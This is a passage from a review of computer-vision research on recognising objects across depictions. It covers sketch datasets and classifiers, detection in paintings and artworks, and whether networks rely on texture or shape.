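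Linear probing lost its advantage with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without class labels. This happened with both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, but changing only the type of network did not remove the advantage. The paper therefore recommends that researchers use self-supervised pretraining or train from scratch.

Training from scratch gives the most control, but, as the paper acknowledges, it is far from how people build classifiers in practice. Holding out sketches from PACS also leaves only about 6,000 images for training, so a low score might just mean that the network had too little data to learn what a horse looks like.

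Self-supervised pretraining avoids this shortage of images, but it removes only the labels, so a network trained on unlabelled web images may still have seen thousands of sketches of horses. To claim that sketches are an unseen style, a researcher would also have to remove them from the pretraining images.

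## Recognising free-hand sketches, from TU-Berlin to Quick, Draw!

ImageNet-Sketch came from an image search, so many of its drawings are finished pictures that someone chose to put online. A free-hand sketch, by contrast, is what someone with no art training draws in seconds or minutes when asked for, say, a teapot. PACS takes its sketches from two collections of this kind, TU-Berlin and Sketchy, and DomainNet takes its doodles from a third, Quick, Draw!

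Free-hand sketches usually have few strokes and vary a lot in detail. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans*, point out that one person draws a human figure as a stick man and another as a detailed portrait, though both drawings have the same label. Proportions are often wrong too. Sangkloy, Burnell and colleagues (2016), in *The Sketchy Database*, mention elephants with oversized ears, spiders with smiling mouths and bodies with stick limbs, but add that other people usually understand such sketches.

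Some marks in free-hand sketches are closer to symbols than to outlines. An arm in a photograph has two long edges, while a stick man's arm is a single line that follows neither. Shared edges therefore help less in recognising these sketches than in recognising traced drawings.

Touchscreens and drawing programs also record the order of the strokes, which a scanned drawing or a photograph doesn't have.

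### The TU-Berlin sketches

Eitz, Hays and Alexa made the first large collection of such drawings for *How Do Humans Sketch Objects?* (2012). They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, gave them a category name, such as "airplane", with no picture to copy, and asked for a sketch that other people would clearly recognise as belonging to that category. According to Hays's lecture slides on the project, *Sketching and More Crowdsourcing*, 1,350 people spent 741 hours drawing. The participants produced 20,000 sketches, 80 for each of 250 categories, taking an average of just over two minutes per sketch.

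In a second study on Mechanical Turk, workers identified the category of a sketch correctly 73.1% of the time. They recognised 99% or 100% of the sketches of T-shirts, flowers, snakes and combs. But they identified only 11% of the pandas, calling 44% bears and 30% teddy bears. They identified 21% of the tyres and called 44% wheels.

It would be unfair to call these failures of recognition, because a black-and-white sketch of a panda may have nothing to distinguish it from other bears, and two concentric circles could equally be a wheel or a tyre. The 73% figure measures how often viewers identified the exact word the drawer had been given, so it depends on the drawer's skill and the list of categories as well as on the viewer. It is also an average over workers who differed greatly in ability or patience. Hays singles out one worker who judged 250 sketches and got 85% right.

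Eitz and colleagues also built a classifier, which worked like this:

1. Take many small patches of the sketch and describe each by the directions of the lines in it.
2. Match each patch to the most similar items in a list of 500 typical patches, called visual words.
3. Add up how often each visual word occurs. The sketch is now a list of 500 numbers.
4. Give this list to 250 support vector machines, one for each category. Each is a simple classifier that has learned a boundary between its own category's sketches and all the others.
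5. Choose the category whose machine returns the highest score.

This method reached 56% accuracy, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. A simpler method, which gave each sketch the label of the most similar training sketches, reached 44%.

Counting visual words discards most of the information about where they were. In Biederman's example, a cup and a pail have the same parts in different arrangements, so their counts could be similar. That may be one reason why the classifier struggled with different categories than people did. Hays lists two categories in which it recognised only 7% of the sketches while people recognised about 80%. It did better than people on some others, reaching 96% on one where they managed 73%.

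### What Sketch-a-Net changed

By 2015 convolutional networks had overtaken earlier methods on photographs, but Yu and colleagues thought the networks' design was wrong for sketches. They built a network called Sketch-a-Net with three main changes to that design.

The first change was to use larger filters. Texture can show whether a small round patch in a photograph is an eye or a button, but in a sketch both are just circles, so the network has to use what surrounds them to tell them apart. Yu and colleagues made the filters in the first layer 15 pixels wide, when the best networks for photographs used filters three pixels wide. They also left out a step that evens out brightness, since line drawings don't need it. The network has 8.5 million parameters, about a seventh as many as AlexNet.

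The second change added stroke order. The program divides each sketch's strokes into early, middle and late groups. The network then receives six images at once: each group separately, the first two together, the last two together, and the whole sketch. People tend to draw the main outline first and add details later, so the groups contain different kinds of information.

Yu and colleagues trained five copies of the network, each on sketches blurred to a different degree, to handle sketches with different levels of detail. They combined the copies' internal features into a list of 2,560 numbers for each sketch. To classify a new sketch, the system finds the five training sketches with the most similar lists and counts their labels as votes.

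Yu and colleagues trained on two thirds of the TU-Berlin sketches and tested on the remaining third, repeating this so that each third was the test set once. The table compares their results with earlier ones.

| System | Accuracy on TU-Berlin |
|---|---|
| Visual words with support vector machines (Eitz and colleagues) | 56% |
| AlexNet features learned from photographs, with a classifier trained on sketches | 67.1% |
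| AlexNet trained on sketches | 68.6% |
| Best earlier method with hand-designed features | 68.9% |
| Sketch-a-Net, one network, no stroke order | 72.2% |
| Sketch-a-Net, one network, with stroke order | 72.6% |
| People | 73.1% |
| Sketch-a-Net, full system | 74.9% |

Stroke order added only 0.4 points. The new network design accounts for most of the improvement over AlexNet. Combining five networks added another 2.3 points, without which Sketch-a-Net would have scored slightly below the human figure.

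Yu and colleagues conclude from AlexNet's lower scores that sketches need their own network design. But AlexNet may have scored lower because its 60 million parameters were too many for about 13,000 training sketches, even with shifted, rotated and mirrored copies added. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because Sketch-a-Net is both smaller than AlexNet and designed differently.

### Whether it beat people

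The paper's title claims that Sketch-a-Net beats humans, and it did score 1.8 points higher on this dataset. But it had trained on about 53 labelled sketches from each category, made by the same group of workers under the same instructions, and could compare each new sketch with all of them. The human raters had not been trained on the collection and relied on their general knowledge of objects and drawings.

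The categories where Sketch-a-Net did best show why this matters. TU-Berlin has separate categories for seagulls, pigeons, flying birds and standing birds. People averaged 24.8% on these four, and Sketch-a-Net averaged 42.5%. On seagulls alone, people scored 2.5% and Sketch-a-Net scored 23.9%. A rater who calls a drawing of a seagull in flight a "flying bird" has described it correctly but is marked wrong. From fifty examples of each category, a network could learn that workers asked to draw a seagull tended to draw it in a particular way, even if that had little to do with how seagulls look.

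Sketch-a-Net got about 57 more of the 320 sketches in the bird categories right than people did, which explains only part of its lead of about 360 sketches across the full collection. It could well have the same advantage in other overlapping categories, such as tyres and wheels.

A fairer comparison would let people study the same labelled training sketches as the network, or test the network on sketches from a different collection. Hays's worker with 85% accuracy already scored ten percentage points higher than Sketch-a-Net. This worker was exceptional, and the 250 sketches may have been easier than average, but the result makes it unlikely that 73% is close to the limit of human ability.

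The result is still an achievement in learning to classify sketches, but it doesn't measure whether people or networks generalise better to a kind of picture they haven't studied.

### Sketches of particular photographs

TU-Berlin's sketches have no corresponding photographs. The Sketchy database pairs about 70,000 sketches with photographs of objects from 125 categories. Sangkloy and colleagues showed workers a photograph, hid it, and asked them to draw the object from memory. The workers couldn't trace the photograph, so the sketches have the usual distortions, but each shows the particular rabbit or teapot that the worker saw.

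The pairs make a harder task possible, finding the exact photograph that a person was drawing. Sangkloy and colleagues note that many search systems just identify the category of a sketch and return photographs from that category. Such a system can find photographs of horses but can't pick out the one of a horse facing left with its head down. To do that, it has to match the pose and parts in the sketch to those in the photograph, despite the sketch's distortions.

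Sketchy therefore provides better evidence about what sketches and photographs share. But a network trained on its pairs learns from many examples of how people turn photographs into sketches, so its success is weak evidence of what it could have learned from photographs alone.

### Quick, Draw! and the drawings that a network can guess

In the online game Quick, Draw!, which Google launched in 2016, a player has 20 seconds to draw a given word while a neural network tries to guess it. *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset* (Jana and Lovejoy, 2017) reported that 20 million people had made 800 million drawings. Google's *Introducing a Web Component and Data API for Quick, Draw!* (2018) put the total at over a billion. Google has released 50,426,266 of them, by TensorFlow's count, in 345 categories. That is roughly 146,000 per category, compared with 80 in TU-Berlin.

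Each drawing is a series of timed pen positions. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Quick, Draw!*, it comes with other information, including the word the player was asked to draw, the player's country, and whether the game's network recognised the drawing.

A round of Quick, Draw! ends when the network guesses the word, so the player stops drawing. Someone drawing eyeglasses might finish two circles and a bridge, see the correct guess, and never draw the arms. The stored drawing then has just enough detail for that network, which may be more or less than another network or a person would need.

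The record of which drawings the network recognised can introduce a second kind of selection. A researcher who wants clean data might keep only those drawings. Suppose players make 1,000 drawings of shoes, and the network is much better at recognising trainers than high heels. With these invented figures, the selection would go like this:

| Type of shoe | Drawings | Share recognised | Drawings kept |
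|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 700 | 90% | 630 |
| High heels | 300 | 20% | 60 |

Trainers make up 70% of the original drawings but 91% of those kept. Testing a new classifier on only the kept drawings would inflate its score, because an earlier network had already removed most of the drawings that were hard for the new classifier. The full release includes the unrecognised drawings, so researchers can avoid this problem.

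Jana and Lovejoy looked at more than 115,000 drawings of shoes and found that the great majority resembled a trainer. They report that the game's own network likewise learned to recognise only this style as a shoe.

A player who draws a high heel, fails, and then succeeds with a trainer has a reason to draw a trainer next time. If Google then trains the network on the new drawings, it will become even better at recognising trainers and give players still more reason to draw them. Jana and Lovejoy don't measure whether players changed their habits, so this effect on players is a plausible guess. Comparing the same players' first and later attempts at a word would test it.

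Players' drawing habits also vary by country. Thu-Huong Ha and Nikhil Sonnad analysed the game's drawings for the news site Quartz in 2017, and found that 86% of the Americans in their sample drew circles anticlockwise, while 80% of the Japanese drew them clockwise. This matters only to a program that uses stroke order, but other habits change the finished picture. Chairs face forwards in some countries and sideways in others, and mug handles point in different directions. Jana and Lovejoy found that cats, trees and other natural things looked much more alike across countries. The game was available only in English at the time, and most of its drawings came from the United States and Europe, so a classifier trained on them will learn those countries' habits best.

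Google's *A look at one billion drawings from around the world* mentions sketch-rnn among the models its researchers trained on the drawings. David Ha and Douglas Eck designed sketch-rnn to produce drawings rather than name them. It treats a sketch as a sequence of pen movements and learns to predict the next movement from the earlier ones, including when to lift the pen. This lets it finish a half-drawn cat, but it can't learn about cats from photographs, which have no pen movements.

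### SketchTransfer: labels for photographs only

*SketchTransfer* (Lamb, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) used Quick, Draw! to test transfer much more directly. A network trains on labelled photographs and, in some versions of the test, unlabelled sketches, and then has to name new sketches.

The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Lamb and colleagues rendered the Quick, Draw! sketches at the same size. The game has no deer, so the test covers nine classes, and random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The sketches are split into 90,000 for training and 22,500 for testing, and none has a matching photograph.

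The table shows some of the results. Each is an average of two runs.

| Training | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs, ordinary training | 23.3% |
| Photographs, with instance normalisation | 35.8% |
| Photographs, best combination of methods | 38.7% |
| Photographs and unlabelled sketches, best combination | 58.9% |
| Labelled sketches | 87.3% |

Instance normalisation rescales the network's internal responses to each image so that they have a standard average and spread, which removes some differences in contrast between images. It raised accuracy by more than 12 points without any training on sketches, so much of the original failure may have come from the unusual contrast of black lines on white rather than from the shapes.

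The best method with unlabelled sketches combines several techniques. One of them trains a second network to tell photographs from sketches using the recognition network's internal features, and trains the recognition network to make that impossible. This makes the features of photographs and sketches more alike, so the labels learned from photographs are more likely to apply to sketches.

Another technique, virtual adversarial training, discourages the network from changing its answer when an image changes only slightly. It adds this penalty:

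$$\mathcal{L}_v(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x+r)\big)\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities the network predicts for image $x$, $r$ is a change to the pixels no larger than $\epsilon$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. The penalty is large if some tiny change would alter the prediction a lot. It doesn't use the correct label, so it works on unlabelled sketches. If sketches of horses resemble one another more than they resemble sketches of trucks, the penalty pushes the network to give all the horses the same label.

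Even the best network often confused both cats and horses with dogs. Lamb and colleagues note that many people draw only the face of a cat or dog, and that the clearest difference is often that cats have pointed ears and dogs have round ones. Photographs show the ears too, but a network that can tell cats from dogs by their fur may not learn to use the ears. The network trained only on photographs did best on aeroplanes, trucks and ships, and adding unlabelled sketches to the training helped most with animals.

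One combination that used unlabelled sketches scored only 17.6%, worse than ordinary training on photographs. The approach that reached 58.9% here had scored over 95% on a popular test of transfer between two sets of digits, so success on digits was a poor guide to success on sketches.

The test is easier than it sounds because the unlabelled sketches include exactly 10,000 from each of the nine classes and nothing else. Someone must have known what the sketches showed to put together such a set. A random collection of doodles would also contain sandwiches, snowmen and faces, which would make the right groups harder to find.

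Other features make the task harder. Lamb and colleagues counted sketches of lions and tigers as cats, though the cats in CIFAR-10 are mostly domestic ones. A network trained on photographs could recognise the mane and still have no basis for labelling a lion a cat. A network trained on labelled sketches learns this rule from its examples, which may account for some of its lead. The photographs are also tiny and there are only about 5,000 per class, so the 38.7% is weak evidence of what a network trained on more and larger photographs could do.

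### Learning sketches and transferring to them

Features learned from photographs can be quite useful for recognising sketches. On TU-Berlin, AlexNet's photographic features gave an accuracy of 67.1%, only 1.5 points below AlexNet trained on sketches. But the classifier that used those features had learned from thousands of labelled sketches. In SketchTransfer, the network had no labelled sketches to learn from, and its accuracy was below 40% with only nine classes to choose from.

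The two results come from different networks and very different pictures, so the size of the gap means little. But they suggest that a network can fail on sketches even if its features are good enough to tell them apart. It may separate drawings of cats from drawings of dogs but give them the wrong names. A few labelled sketches could fix that, whereas a network that had never learned to detect a pointed ear would need to learn new features.

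Yu and colleagues also found that the filters in Sketch-a-Net's first layer, learned only from sketches, looked like Gabor filters. These respond to edges and lines in a particular direction, and researchers usually attribute them to learning from natural images. If sketches produce them too, the earliest stage of recognition needs little change between natural images and sketches, and most of the difficulty must come later.

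Photographs don't contain the conventions of drawing, such as giving a spider a smile or representing a person as a circle on five lines. People who recognise a stick man have usually seen hundreds. A network trained only on photographs may therefore fail on such a drawing because it doesn't know the convention, even if it is good at recognising shapes.

More recent work has mostly moved further towards learning from sketches. In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) report that existing open multimodal language models do badly with crude sketches. They trained one on Sketchy, Quick, Draw! and millions of sketches generated from photographs, and use it to find, count and retrieve the objects that a sketch shows. They kept TU-Berlin out of the training data to test the model on an unfamiliar style of sketch. But because the model was trained on so many other line drawings, TU-Berlin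 can only test whether it copes with a new group of sketchers.

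## Recognising objects in paintings and other artworks

Oil paintings have colour, shading and texture, so they look much more like photographs than free-hand sketches do. But objects in them can still be hard to recognise, because they may be tiny, like sheep in the distance, or of an older type, like a Spitfire, and the painter may have distorted the scene on purpose. The art paintings in PACS test little of this difficulty because they cover only seven very distinct classes.

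### One class for every kind of picture

Hall, Cai and colleagues (2015) argue in *Cross-depiction problem* that a program should be able to recognise a horse whether it is photographed, drawn, painted or carved. Training a separate model for each style wouldn't solve this cross-depiction problem, because the number of possible styles is unlimited. They therefore look for something that all pictures of a horse share.

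They suspected that changing the medium alters a picture more than changing the object does. Let $x_P$ be a photograph of a horse, $x_A$ an artwork showing a horse, $y_P$ a photograph of a bicycle, and $d$ the distance between two images. Their hypothesis is that usually

$$d(x_P,x_A)>d(x_P,y_P)$$

To test this, they resized their images to 256 by 256 pixels, reduced each to the four numbers that captured most of the variation, and averaged these numbers for each class and medium. The inequality held in 67% of comparisons. This is only modest support, since random distances would give about 50%. Raw pixels also mostly reflect properties such as overall brightness, so the white paper behind the drawings could account for much of the difference. The features a network learns may behave quite differently.

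### Training on photographs and testing on art

Hall and colleagues used Photo-Art-50, a dataset of 50 classes with 90 to 138 images each, about half photographs and half artworks. The four researchers found the artworks by searching for phrases such as "horse cartoon" and "horse child drawing", as they explain in a companion study, *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (Cai, Corradi and colleagues, 2015). They trained each method on 30 images per class, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits.

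They compared several methods:

- **Visual words** count typical small patches, as in Eitz and colleagues' sketch classifier, but do so for the whole picture and for each quarter of it.
- **The deformable parts model** has one template for the whole object and eight for its parts, and can move the parts around to fit the picture.
- **The multi-labelled graph** also has eight parts, but it learns the typical distance between every pair. It has two descriptions of each part's appearance, intended for photographs and artwork.
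- **Network features** come from a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A simple classifier then learns the 50 classes from these features.

The deformable parts model scores an arrangement by adding up how well each template matches and subtracting a cost for parts that are out of place:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=0}^{8}F_i(p_i)-\sum_{i=1}^{8}c_i(p_i-p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the position of the whole object, $p_1$ to $p_8$ are the positions of its parts, $F_i$ measures the match and $c_i$ is the penalty for moving part $i$.

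The table shows accuracy, with the training images named first in each heading. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Method | Photos, tested on photos | Art, tested on art | Art, tested on photos | Photos, tested on art | Mixture, tested on art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual words | 84% | 74% | 64% | 44% | 69% |
| Deformable parts model | 88% | 83% | 78% | 68% | 80% |
| Network features | 97% | 89% | 91% | 73% | 87% |
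| Multi-labelled graph | 85% | 89% | 83% | 83% | 89% |

Every method except the graph method did clearly worst when trained on photographs and tested on art. Training on art and testing on photographs was easier, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of art. A simpler explanation for the network features is that the network had already been trained on photographs from ImageNet.

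Including some art in the 30 training images raised the network features' accuracy on art from 73% to 87% and lowered their accuracy on photographs by only one point. Much of the original drop was therefore easy to repair. Three methods designed to align photographs with art scored between 29% and 32% on art, below the 36% of a simple classifier without alignment.

### The case for the arrangement of parts

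Hall and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of an object's parts changes less between media than the parts' appearance does. Two eyes, a nose and a mouth make a face only in the right arrangement. In their experiments, the deformable parts model reached 68% on art after training on photographs, while visual words based on the same kind of edge measurements reached 29%.

The methods in this comparison differ in more than how they treat the arrangement of parts. The deformable parts model searches the picture for an object and can ignore the background, while the visual-word method describes the entire picture. The graph's second description of each part may also have helped, although it was learned only from photographs and so can't capture what the part looks like in art.

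The graph did less well at detection, which requires locating an object as well as naming it. Cai and colleagues report that its score fell from 89% on photographs to 71% on art when trained only on photographs. The deformable parts model fell from 96% to 73%. The graph's steady performance in classification is therefore weaker evidence for a general solution than it first appears.

The arrangement of an object's parts is also not enough to recognise it. A model that used only this structure got more than 85% right on 13 classes, but only around 20% in a later, larger test. Another model labelled the parts with simple shapes such as circles and squares. It reached 64% on art after training on photographs, and 67% on photographs after training on art. It worked about as well in either direction, but its accuracy was low on both media.

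### Finding objects in 210,000 oil paintings

Elliot Crowley and Andrew Zisserman at the University of Oxford wanted to help art historians find paintings of particular objects. A historian studying how painters depicted trains, for example, has to find the paintings by hand or from memory. A classifier trained on photographs could find them instead.

For *The State of the Art* (2014), Crowley and Zisserman made a test collection of 8,629 paintings from Your Paintings (later renamed Art UK), a collection of over 210,000 oil paintings. The test paintings show ten kinds of object, such as boats, cows, chairs and aeroplanes. Crowley and Zisserman took the labels from the paintings' titles and from tags added by the public. They left out people as a category because taggers often don't mention them.

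The program ranks the paintings by how likely they are to contain, say, a cow. Precision at $k$, written $P_k$, is the share of the first $k$ paintings that do contain one. Average precision summarises the whole ranking, and in its basic form is

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_k r_k P_k$$

where $R$ is the number of paintings with cows, and $r_k$ is 1 if the painting at rank $k$ has a cow and 0 if it doesn't. If there are two such paintings and the program ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.75.

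The next table shows the mean over the ten classes, using results from this paper and from *The Art of Detection* (Crowley and Zisserman, 2016). Fisher vectors are a hand-designed summary of small image patches. The other features come from networks trained on ImageNet photographs.

| Features | Classifier trained on paintings | Classifier trained on photographs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
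| Fisher vectors | 59% | 36% | 23 |
| VGG-M, an 8-layer network | 67.8% | 52.9% | 14.9 |
| VD-16, a 16-layer network | 70.8% | 56.8% | 14.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 75.0% | 62.3% | 12.7 |

A classifier trained only on photographs with ResNet-152 features did better than one trained on paintings with Fisher vectors, so better features mattered more than training on the right kind of image. The gap between training on photographs and training on paintings also narrowed with each better network, though more slowly after the first.

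The gap between training on photographs and training on paintings was small among the top results. With ResNet-152 features, an average of 93.4% of the first 50 paintings were correct after training on photographs, compared with 98.0% after training on paintings. Most of the missed objects were in paintings further down the list.

*In Search of Art* (Crowley and Zisserman, 2015) describes a search system for words outside the ten classes. In about seven seconds, it downloads up to 200 photographs of whatever the user types, trains a classifier on them and ranks the full collection. Results for 200 test words were generally good. The mistakes suggest that the system relied on shape and colour. Searches for wheels and buttons tended to return other round things, and a search for fire returned paintings with a lot of red and orange.

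### Distant sheep and old aeroplanes

Crowley and Zisserman give three reasons why classifiers trained on photographs miss objects in paintings. A few paintings are highly abstract. Some objects look different from their modern versions, as a wartime Spitfire does from a commercial jet. Others are very small, like a boat in a seascape. Only the first reason is clearly about artistic style. For example, a classifier trained without images of Spitfires might also miss one in a photograph.

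To find small objects, they used a detector that proposes up to 300 rectangular regions in each painting and classifies each one separately. The detector was trained only on photographs. For sheep, it raised average precision from 48.7% to 70.6%, slightly above the 68.8% of the classifier trained on paintings. Painted sheep were therefore hard to recognise mostly because of their size. They tend to be smaller than sheep in photographs because painters scatter them across hillsides, whereas photographers usually stand close to them.

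Combining the detector's scores with the ordinary classifier's raised the mean over all ten classes from 62.3% to 68.5%, which closed about half the gap. Some of this gain may have come just from combining two different models, which could also have helped the classifier trained on paintings. The detector did much worse than the classifier on chairs, and it confidently labelled a dragonfly above a table of fruit as an aeroplane. The classifier was given the whole scene, so the table was available as a clue.

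The remaining gap reflects differences in style and content, because a classifier trained on paintings learns about both brushwork and subjects such as Spitfires. Testing the photograph-trained classifier on photographs of Spitfires and antique furniture would help separate the two. If it also failed on those, the painter's style would not be the cause.

### People in Picasso's paintings

Cubist painters broke objects into pieces and showed them from several viewpoints at once. Ginosar, Haas and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting People in Cubist Art*, used such paintings to compare how well people and machines detect human figures. Eighteen people, mostly undergraduates, drew boxes around the figures in 218 Picasso paintings and rated how lifelike the figures were on a five-point scale. Each painting had 14 or 15 raters, and the median of their boxes served as the correct answer.

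Four detectors trained on photographs then did the same task. Two were part-based, including the deformable parts model. The third used a single rigid template, and the fourth, R-CNN, used features from a convolutional network. The deformable parts model did best, with an average precision of 38%, close to its 41% on ordinary photographs. But Picasso usually filled most of the canvas with one person, so a large box placed at random had a good chance of counting as correct. Many of the photographs contained no people, which made the photograph test harder.

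People did far better. Ginosar and colleagues measured them with the F-measure, which combines precision $P$, the share of a person's boxes that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of figures that the person finds:

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Most raters scored around 0.9. Their scores and the detectors' scores fell as the figures became less lifelike. The two part-based detectors followed the human pattern most closely, while the rigid template did poorly on all but the most lifelike group. Ginosar and colleagues take this as support for the theory that the brain represents objects by their parts.

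The similar decline may simply reflect less reliable reference boxes for the most fragmented figures, which would lower every score, whatever the method. The boxes came from the raters themselves, who presumably disagreed more about those figures. The most lifelike groups also contained few paintings.

### People-Art and the test of layout

People-Art is a broader test that includes photographs, cartoons and works from 41 art movements. Only 520 of its 1,617 test images contain labelled people, so a detector can't succeed by always guessing that someone is in the middle. A detected box $A$ counts as correct if its overlap with the true box $B$ satisfies

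$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}>0.5$$

Westlake, Cai and Hall (2016), in *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs*, started with a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet. After further training on photographs of people and other objects, it had an average precision of 43% on People-Art. Training it further on People-Art raised this to 59%. They found that the first three or four layers needed no retraining for art, which suggests that the differences between photographs and art matter mainly in the later layers.

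Including paintings without people in training improved the detection of people. The standard procedure takes background examples only from regions that slightly overlap a person, which excludes these paintings. When Westlake and colleagues allowed all background regions, average precision on the validation images rose from 43.9% to 50.0%. They had expected this, since a network trained on art only around people might treat brushstrokes as a sign of a person. Many of the network's remaining mistakes were boxes that left out limbs or covered several people, and it also mistook some animals for people.

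They then used a neural network to test Hall and colleagues' idea about arrangement. Their detector normally divides each region into a grid and keeps the strongest responses in every cell, which preserves roughly where a face-like pattern is. When they replaced the grid with a single cell, average precision fell from 59% to 40%, slightly below that of the version trained on photographs with its grid intact. The results were similar for two smaller networks.

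Westlake and colleagues conclude that structure stays the same across styles. Layout clearly helped, but it may help just as much with photographs, because a detector that can't locate the head will have trouble placing a box around the body. Testing the same change on photographs would show whether layout matters more for art.

YOLO, a network that processes the whole image at once, was the best detector on the Picasso paintings. Trained only on photographs, it reached 53%, against 38% for the deformable parts model and at most 45% for the networks trained on People-Art. A network without an explicit model of parts could therefore beat one of the main part-based methods on the material that suited that method best. Later results with neural features supported the idea that layout matters, but not that parts need to be built into the program by hand.

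### Clip art, watercolours and comics

Three datasets come closer to isolating style, because they reuse classes from a standard collection of photographs. *Cross-Domain Weakly-Supervised Object Detection through Progressive Domain Adaptation* (2018) introduced Clipart1k, with 1,000 images in 20 classes, and Watercolor2k and Comic2k, with 2,000 images each in six classes: bicycles, birds, cars, cats, dogs and people. The researchers searched for places such as "pasture" to get crowded clip-art scenes rather than single objects. They left out oil paintings because these usually show one person in the centre, which makes detection trivial and is also a good objection to the Picasso test.

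*DETR with Additional Global Aggregation for Cross-domain Weakly Supervised Object Detection* (2023) reports earlier methods' results on Clipart1k, which has 500 training images and 500 test images. A method that learned from labelled photographs and unlabelled clip art averaged 38.1%. Two methods that learned only from clip art labelled with class names, without boxes, averaged about 8%. The first method scored 65.5% on motorbikes and 58.3% on cows, but 12.5% on dogs and 9.3% on sheep. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the test images are spread over 20 classes.

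Researchers still use these tests. *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained on more than 110,000 photographs from two collections. It was tested on all 1,000 Clipart1k images, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones from the 500-image test set.

### Making photographs look like paintings

Labelling people in thousands of paintings takes a lot of work. Style transfer avoids most of it by giving already labelled photographs the look of a chosen painting. The people stay in place, so the existing bounding boxes still fit. *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer* (2021) used this technique to make a training set of 58,672 restyled photographs with almost 240,000 labelled people, compared with only 1,324 in the People-Art training set. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence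 for Geometry-Based Feature Extraction, Analysis and Synthesis in Artistic Images* (2024), style transfer helps detectors that rely on texture but not those that rely on shape.

Restyling changes the surface of a photograph but leaves its content modern. It can add visible brushstrokes to a skateboarder in jeans, but a detector trained on such images won't learn about armour, court dress or the poses that painters gave to saints. Restyling also can't rearrange a face as a Cubist would.

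### Models trained on images and captions

Models trained on captioned web images can learn from art directly. *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (2024), which uses object detection to help people explore art collections, describes such models as a great leap in cross-depiction detection and as precise enough for practical use. This makes them useful to museums, but domain contamination makes their success weak evidence of transfer from photographs. The training images may even include copies of famous test paintings, with their titles in the captions.

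Captions may also teach a model what symbols mean, which detection benchmarks such as People-Art don't test. In Christian art, a bearded man holding keys is often Saint Peter. A detector can find the man and the keys in a realistic painting, but it must have learned this convention to recognise the saint, and training on photographs of ordinary men with keys would not teach it.

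## Whether classifiers rely on texture or shape

According to the texture hypothesis, convolutional networks rely more on an object's surface texture than on its overall shape. A classifier trained on photographs might, for example, recognise an elephant by its wrinkled grey skin rather than by its trunk and ears. That would explain low scores on sketches, because a pencil sketch of an elephant keeps the trunk but leaves out most of the skin's texture.

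Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the best-known case that classifiers rely on texture. They define texture as a region of an image with the same statistics throughout. By this definition, a picture packed with bottles is a texture because any part of it looks much like any other, even though a single bottle is an object.

### How much small patches reveal

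Small patches of a photograph are often enough to label it. Geirhos and colleagues cite results for BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small square patches of an image and can't relate distant parts to each other.

| Largest patch the network can use | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% |
| No such limit (ordinary ResNet-50) | 92.9% |

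The images are 224 pixels wide, so a 9-pixel patch covers less than a five-hundredth of the picture. Such a patch might show fur or feathers in a photograph, but in a line drawing it would show blank paper or a bit of line that could belong to almost anything.

BagNets show that a network can label most ImageNet photographs from local detail, but they don't show that an ordinary ResNet-50 does so. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested ordinary networks on silhouettes and edge maps made from photographs. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the difference was even larger on the edge maps. But these images look so unlike the training photographs that the networks might have failed for reasons other than the missing texture.

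### Images with conflicting shape and texture

The next test used images that contain both cues but make them point to different classes. Geirhos and colleagues made and used these cue-conflict images as follows:

1. Take a photograph of an object on a white background, such as a cat. There were 160 of these, ten for each of 16 broad classes such as cats, elephants, clocks and bottles.
2. Take one of 48 texture images, such as a close-up of elephant skin.
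3. Check that all four networks in the study classify both images correctly, since a wrong answer to the combined image would otherwise be hard to interpret.
4. Use style transfer to give the cat the texture of the elephant.
5. Have networks and people choose one of the 16 classes. A network's 1,000 ImageNet classes are grouped for this purpose, so "tabby cat" counts as "cat".

Ten people saw each of 1,280 such images for a fraction of a second and clicked on an icon for its class. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The analysis left out images whose shape and texture came from the same class.

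If $N_S$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $N_T$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_S}{N_S+N_T}$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 images and gives 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. The formula ignores the 20 other answers, so very different networks can have the same score. These figures are invented:

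| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| B | 2 | 6 | 92 | 25% |
| C | 8 | 2 | 90 | 80% |

Network C has by far the highest shape bias, yet it names fewer than half as many shapes correctly as network A. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the images where a network correctly names either the shape or the texture, so it does not measure how often the network is correct.

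People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Even people told to ignore shape and choose the texture showed a substantial shape bias.

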